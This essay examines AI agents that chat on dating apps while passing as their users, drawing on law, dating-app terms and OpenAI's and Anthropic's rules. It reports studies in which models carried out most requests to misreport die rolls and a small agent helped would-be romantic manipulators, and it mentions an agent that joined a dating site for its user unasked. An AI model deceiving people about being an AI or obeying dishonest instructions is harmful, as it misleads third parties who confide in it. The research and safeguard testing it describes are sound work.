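China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. An agent that imitates Owen and flirts with Katie for three weeks comes close to that description. But the provider must tell "users" that they are dealing with AI, which raises the same problem as the American laws. The rules also exclude work assistants,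 so the maker of a general-purpose agent could say that it never offered emotional interaction.

The rules also forbid providers from damaging users' real relationships. That clause seems aimed at chatbots that people come to prefer to their friends, though it arguably also applies to an agent that takes over a user's friendships. Fines are usually about $1,500 to $15,000, far less than the EU's.

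An earlier regulation from China's central government, the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), does put a duty on private users. Article 10 requires people who publish AI-generated content online to declare it and use the platform's labelling tools, and forbids anyone to remove or hide a label maliciously. The duty to declare would clearly apply to AI-generated text that Owen posted publicly, but it is less likely to apply to his private messages to Katie, because messaging one person isn't publishing in the ordinary sense.

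China also introduced rules on AI agents in July 2026, according to Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*.

### A hidden agent instead of a hidden principal

Courts have dealt with hidden parties for centuries, but the hidden party was usually the principal. Suppose Tom buys a car from a dealer without mentioning that he is buying it for his brother Owen. In English and American common law, Owen is an "undisclosed principal". He can generally enforce the contract, and the dealer can hold either brother to it. This is fair enough, because a dealer rarely minds who the real buyer is.

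Courts make exceptions when the buyer's identity matters. In Said v Butt (1920), a man knew that a London theatre wouldn't sell him a ticket for a first night because he had quarrelled with its management, so a friend bought one for him without saying whom it was for. The theatre turned the man away, and the court held that he had no contract with it.

Katie, by contrast, knows who the principal is but not that he has an agent. Agency law has no comparable rules for this, probably because it seldom matters in business. If a secretary writes to the dealer in Owen's name and with his permission, the dealer still gets the buyer he expected. But Katie hasn't agreed to anything yet, and she is using the messages to decide whether she likes the man she believes wrote them.

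The closest comparison is a contract that one particular person has to perform. Someone who commissions a portrait from a famous painter can refuse one by the painter's assistant, even if it is a better likeness. Battisti's view of apologies is much the same. But Katie has no contract with Owen, so she couldn't sue him for sending a substitute. An AI system isn't a legal person, so the law treats it as Owen's tool rather than his agent.

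### What dating apps' terms say

Dating apps can forbid conduct that the law allows. Tinder's *使用条款* (2026), the Chinese edition of its terms of use, took effect on 1 March 2026 and bans users from sharing an account or misrepresenting their identity. Users also need Tinder's written consent to use outside software, explicitly including AI, that interacts directly with the service or with other members' content. ConductAtlas' *Tinder Terms of Use*, which tracks the English edition, had recorded no changes by mid-October.

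A program like Zhadan's would break these terms, and so would ViDA's closers, who logged in as their clients. Pasting in an AI-written joke is a harder case. Tinder's terms make users responsible for any AI-generated content they share, which suggests that sharing it is allowed. But the terms also count direct messages as members' content. If Owen pastes a match's message into ChatGPT to get a reply, he is arguably using an outside AI system on her content, which the terms forbid. Tinder may not have meant to ban something so common.

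Tinder's *Community Guidelines* include the line "People want to meet the real you" and forbid using outside apps to "game the system". Penalties range from a warning to a ban, which can extend to Hinge and the company's other apps. The guidelines don't require Owen to tell his match about the agent, and Tinder doesn't promise to tell her either.

In 2024, Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, imagined AI concierges dating each other, but she now rejects bots that flirt for users. Nuusflits' *Bumble founder Whitney Wolfe Herd rejects AI dating bots* quotes her promise of "No AI openers, no AI generated bios". The promise covers the features Bumble will build, so it doesn't stop anyone from pasting in a line from ChatGPT.

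### Whether private users should have a legal duty

The Commission gives good reasons for telling people that they are dealing with AI. Knowing this lets them make informed decisions, avoid relying on the system too much, and judge how far to trust what they read. These reasons apply at least as much to Katie, who may be about to tell the agent about her father's illness, as to somebody asking a shop's chatbot about a refund.

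Making only companies responsible also leaves a gap. Owen could edit the notice out of an open-source agent, or look for an agent from a company that ignores the rules. Requiring users to disclose would cover both cases. It might also ease the disclosure paradox that Sahebi and colleagues described. If everyone had to disclose, doing so would be less unusual, and matches might hold it against people less.

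But enforcement would be very difficult. Katie probably can't tell that software wrote the messages, and the best evidence is on Owen's computer. To prove a case, an official might have to read weeks of the couple's private messages, including what Katie wrote about her father. Many complaints would probably come after a break-up, when one partner was angry and remembered events differently from the other. Punishing Owen for hiding a chatbot would also be odd when English law doesn't punish him for lying about it to persuade Katie to have sex with him.

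A broad duty to disclose AI use could also force people to reveal private facts about themselves. A man with dyslexia might have to explain to every match why he uses AI to correct his messages. Someone who can't type might have to reveal that they rely on software to turn a few words into a full sentence. An immigrant who writes in Polish and sends a machine translation would need a disclaimer on every text, even though the thoughts are his own.

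Most of these objections no longer apply if the duty covers only agents that send messages their users haven't read. The man with dyslexia and the person who can't type both decide what to say and approve the result, so neither would have to explain anything. The immigrant may not be able to check the translation, but the Commission already leaves automated translation tools outside Article 50(1), and a law for private users could do the same. Owen's jokes from ChatGPT would remain legal, which seems right because they do so little harm.

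The best way to handle the problem of proof is probably to keep the main duty on companies and forbid users to remove or disable the notice, much as China forbids people to strip labels from AI content. An investigator would then only have to find out whether Owen had tampered with the software, not how much of each message he wrote. Dating apps could also help, because they can detect when an account answers forty matches at once in the middle of the night. Some users would still avoid detection, particularly those who can write their own software, but Katie would be much more likely to learn that she was talking to a machine before she told it anything important.

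## What an AI agent should do when asked to pass as its user

Even when the law does little to help a match, the agent itself may help. Unlike a scheduled text, a modern AI model can recognise that its user wants to deceive somebody, and its developer can train it to respond in a particular way.

Suppose Ruth is dating again after a divorce. Chatting to strangers makes her so anxious that she usually gives up before anyone suggests meeting. When she matches with Ben on Hinge, she connects an AI agent to her account and tells it to chat with him until he agrees to meet, and never to mention AI. She wants to meet him, but she doesn't plan to read the conversation until the date is in her calendar.

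### OpenAI's rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The edition of 27 October 2025, since revised, ranks instructions by their authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override the "root" rules, such as the ban on helping to build weapons. Rules that only OpenAI can change rank next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the models, and then instructions from users. Each rule in the Model Spec also has a rank, which determines whether a user such as Ruth can switch it off.

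The rule against lying covers Ben. By default, a model shouldn't mislead "the user, developer, or third parties", whether by saying something false, including a white lie, or by withholding a fact that would materially change their understanding. But this rule ranks at user level, so Ruth can override it explicitly. That makes sense when a user wants invented statistics for a satirical article, since readers don't expect them to be true. It is an odd way to protect Ben, because the person who benefits from deceiving him is the one who can permit it.

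Ruth explicitly told the agent to keep quiet about AI, but she didn't tell it to say that it is human. If Ben asks whether he is talking to a bot, her instruction justifies refusing to answer much better than it justifies lying. OpenAI also prefers a refusal to a lie when a model has to protect confidential instructions, and it allows a lie only if the instructions are explicitly confidential. One could argue that "never mention AI" meets that condition, so the rules don't settle what the agent should tell him. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company wants its chatbot, Fred, to hide that it runs on GPT-4. In the approved answer, Fred is evasive about the model but admits to being a bot.

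Ruth can't override the rule that models should operate within the law. If she and Ben lived in Dublin, where Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires such an agent to identify itself as an AI, the agent should ignore her instruction to hide this. She also can't override a rule that limits synthetic speech to preset voices. Where the law allows it, the agent could write to Ben as Ruth, but it couldn't phone him in a copy of her voice.

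OpenAI expects its models to write in a user's voice quite readily. If someone wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, the model should ask what tone she wants and which memories to include, because a generic card wouldn't be much use to her. The example doesn't suggest that the husband should know about the help.

The rules on acting alone are stricter, and they would have helped Jack Luo, whose agent put him on MoltMatch without asking. The agent and its user have to agree on what it may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must check back. The agreement needs an expiry time, and any other agent that takes over part of the work has to keep to the same limits. A model advising someone about a difficult colleague or classmate must never message that person on its own initiative. Under these rules, Ruth's agent should ask her before it starts whether it may tell Ben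 about the divorce and how long to keep trying.

OpenAI adds that using its models to mislead people may break its separate usage policies. The company can then act against the user's account, though probably after Ben had been talking to the agent for some time. It also promises not to allow "targeted or scaled" manipulation. That promise would be easier to apply to a program that courts thousands of women than to an anxious person with one match.

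### Anthropic's rules

In January 2026, Anthropic published the current form of its rules for Claude, which it calls a constitution. The Decoder explains that Claude's "principals" are the parties whose instructions it should weigh: Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Ruth is therefore a principal, but Ben isn't.

Under the constitution, Claude should still be honest and considerate towards people like Ben. In the constitution's example of a negotiation, Claude should be honest with the other side but not represent their interests. Claude should basically never lie to anyone it interacts with, or mislead them with technically true statements. It should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. The constitution's list of standards for a conscientious professional also includes not deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf.

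A user can ask Claude to play a human character in a game because she knows she is talking to an AI. Ben doesn't know that, and Ruth can't consent for him. On a plain reading, Claude shouldn't chat with Ben as Ruth, even if he never asks whether he is talking to an AI, because the arrangement depends on his believing that Ruth is writing.

Drafting messages for a user is less clear. The constitution's rules on lying apply to Claude's sincere assertions, so writing a persuasive essay for a user doesn't count as lying. If Claude suggests a joke and Ruth sends it, she is the one talking to Ben. But if she has told Claude she means to hide its help, it is arguably helping her deceive him. Neither company has a specific rule about this, or about courtship in general. OpenAI's rules also leave room for an agent that chats on its own and in secret, if the user has explicitly asked for it and the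 law allows it.

A model also may not follow its written rules. OpenAI acknowledged in the October edition that its models didn't yet fully follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced tests to measure how closely the models follow it.

### Five responses to Ruth

The agent could do as Ruth asks, compromise or refuse. The table shows how the two companies' rules apply to five possible responses, assuming no law requires disclosure.

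| Response | What Ben learns | OpenAI's rules of October 2025 | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply, and deny being an AI | A falsehood, if he asks | Unclear, because Ruth asked for silence and not for a lie | Ruled out |
| Comply, but answer truthfully if asked | The truth, if he asks | Allowed if Ruth accepts the exception | Probably ruled out, because he starts with a false belief |
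| Only draft messages for Ruth | Whatever she tells him | Allowed | Generally allowed |
| Disclose at the start | The truth, straight away | Allowed if Ruth agrees | Allowed if Ruth agrees |
| Refuse to help at all | Nothing | Hard to justify | Honest towards Ben, but probably overcautious |

Ruth's privacy is a good reason to comply. If the agent says it is an AI, Ben may ask why she needs one, and she would have to explain her anxiety to a stranger or dodge the question. She is also an adult arranging her own love life. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that control over AI shouldn't rest with a few people. A developer that forbids one way of flirting forbids it for millions of users. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them" (quoted in The Decoder).

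Some people would add that the agent is only a writing tool. Messages written with predictive text don't come with a disclosure, and nobody holds a pen responsible for what its owner writes. OpenAI describes its assistant as "fundamentally a tool". On this view, only Ruth is responsible for how she uses it, and Ben will meet the real Ruth soon anyway.

The comparison with a pen works while Ruth is reading and choosing the words. It fails once she stops, because the agent is then the one asking Ben about his daughter and deciding how to comfort him. The argument from freedom is also limited, because Ruth's freedom to decide what is good for her doesn't include deciding for Ben whom he confides in. She could protect her privacy without deceiving him by telling him she uses an agent without saying why, since he has no right to know her reasons. If the agent understands that it is lying to him,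 it should refuse, much as a human go-between should under the Talmud's rule that there is no agency for wrongdoing.

Answering truthfully if asked would be much better than lying. Ruth wouldn't have to volunteer that she uses an agent, and any match who cared could find out with one question. If every agent answered honestly, daters could rely on the answer.

But Ben would have to think to ask. The people in the cyranoid experiments almost never suspected that a speaker was relaying someone else's words, and many daters would feel rude asking a woman whether she was a bot. The agent would also have to decide what counts as asking. "Do you ever sleep?" might be a joke about her quick replies or a real suspicion. By the time Ben asks outright, he may have told it a lot about himself. The agent would need to warn Ruth in advance, too, or she could learn from an angry match that it had ignored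 her instruction.

An agent that only drafts can read Ben's messages alongside Ruth, suggest replies and leave her to send them. It is then really a writing tool, because Ben's words reach the woman he is writing to, and if a draft claims that she loves sailing, she can delete that before he sees it. She needn't tell anyone about her anxiety. If Ben asks whether she uses AI, the agent can suggest she say that she does, because she gets nervous and it helps her start. It should decline to draft a denial, though under OpenAI's rules she could probably insist on one.

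Ruth may object that she wanted to avoid chatting altogether. Drafts would help her more if she mainly struggles to find words than if she dreads opening the app. She could also start approving drafts without reading them, which would leave Ben no better off than if the agent were chatting alone.

For someone who dreads the app, an open introduction may be more useful than an agent passing as her. With her permission, the agent could write, "I'm an AI system arranging dates for Ruth, and she'd like to meet you for coffee." Ben could then decide whether to go on before telling it anything. He would also know whom the agent spoke for, which Ludwig's account of proxy assertion requires, so it could commit Ruth to Thursday. The agent wouldn't have to keep up weeks of banter to hide what it was, so Ruth and Ben might meet sooner.

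Some matches will leave as a result, and Ruth would get fewer dates than people with hidden agents, which is unfair to her. That is a reason for developers to adopt the same rule, which would reduce her disadvantage. But the agent shouldn't reveal itself to Ben against Ruth's wishes. She gave it access to her account on certain terms, and if it can't accept them, it should tell her so before it writes to anyone.

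There are good reasons for the agent to refuse to help at all. It can't check Ruth's story, and it has little evidence to distinguish her from someone who wants Ben's money or has stolen her photographs. A flat refusal is also harder to argue with than a rule full of exceptions, and Ruth can still write to Ben herself. But refusing would deny her harmless help with wording, and she might switch to an app whose agent lies readily.

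The agent should refuse only the secret, unsupervised chat and offer Ruth a choice between drafts and an open introduction. If she chooses the introduction, the agent should never deny being an AI, even if Ben has forgotten how the conversation began. Ruth would get most of the help she wanted, and Ben would always know when he was talking to software that nobody was supervising.

### How people instruct a machine to cheat

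The case for complying assumes that users take responsibility for what their agents do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that whether they do depends a good deal on how they give instructions.

Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent per point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

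| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can get false reports from the machine without ever asking for them in words. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same.

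The instruction "Chat with him until he agrees to meet" is also a goal. It gives Ruth's agent a reason to invent a love of sailing, even if she doesn't tell it to or want it to.

The 15% figure would probably exaggerate the problem, though, because Ruth typed her request in ordinary language. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions this way, the writers said they had asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, close to the result for explicit rules. The researchers also found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to.

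The larger difference was in how human and AI agents responded to the instructions. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry them out and paid them more if they complied. Many of the people told to cheat fully still reported the rolls honestly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. If Ruth had asked a human friend to impersonate her, the friend might well have objected, but these models probably wouldn't have.

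The researchers then added reminders, from a general remark about fairness and integrity to a flat ban on misreporting the die. The reminders reduced the cheating but usually didn't end it. The flat ban worked best when it came at the end of the user's own instructions. A developer can write such a ban only for lies it foresees. It can easily foresee an agent claiming to be human, but not everything an agent might make up about Ruth to please Ben.

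Much newer models have replaced all four, so the compliance rates are out of date. Also, nobody in the die-roll experiments was hoping to start a relationship with the person they deceived. Such a hope might make people more careful about lying, or less, since many people think a little exaggeration is normal in courtship.

### Whether an agent recognises manipulation

Ruth means Ben no harm, but some users will want to exploit their matches. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tested whether an agent would help such users, and whether it would still help people who feared someone was manipulating them.

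The researchers wrote 110 prompts, half from the perspective of a manipulator and half from that of a possible target. One manipulator wants to keep someone "emotionally hooked" with repeated messages, and another wants to make a false-sounding story more believable. One possible target asks whether it is safe to move to a private app because a new contact keeps urging them to. The prompts range from direct requests to multi-step plans, such as making an urgent plea for money seem reasonable.

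The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software Luo had used, with a small model, Llama 3.2, on a local computer. It had only simulated tools and no internet access. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judged its answers.

The agent gave harmful help on 38 of the 55 prompts from manipulators (69%) and on only one of the 55 from possible victims. With a general safety instruction, it still helped manipulators 60% of the time. The researchers then added a filter for this kind of harm. It replaced an answer with a short refusal if the judge had rated the answer clearly harmful or found that it used tactics such as isolating someone or deceiving them about one's identity. With the filter in place, the judge found no harmful help.

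That zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same judge decided which answers to block and then marked the results. A second judge, GPT-5.4, also found no harmful answers after filtering, which is somewhat reassuring. But the 69% figure for unfiltered answers to manipulators depends heavily on who is judging. GPT-5.4 rated only 36% of those answers as harmful, and three people who checked 60 answers agreed only moderately on which ones were harmful.

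In the main test, the filter also had information about which prompts came from manipulators. Without it, the filter still caught the harmful answers but also blocked a correct answer to a possible victim, who had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to say that nobody else understood them. The filter blocked the answer because an explanation of a manipulative tactic can look a lot like an attempt to use it.

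The filtered agent also struggled with requests that sound like ordinary dating advice. When one user wanted to regain control of a conversation because the other person was pulling away, the agent avoided anything openly coercive but partly accepted control as the aim. Longer scenarios, which included earlier messages, produced harmful help less often, at 30% for manipulators before filtering, but there were only 20 of them.

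Tan and colleagues chose a small model because people can run one on their own computers without a company watching. The results are a reasonable warning about home-made agents but weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The filter checks only text, so it doesn't stop an agent from storing what Ben has confided or messaging him repeatedly. None of the prompts was quite like Ruth's request, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would agree to pass as a well-meaning user.

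Developers could find out how an agent behaves by giving it Ruth's instructions and reading what it sends to simulated matches, including one who asks whether he is talking to a bot. A dating app could also label every message an agent sends, so that Ben would see the label even if the agent lied.
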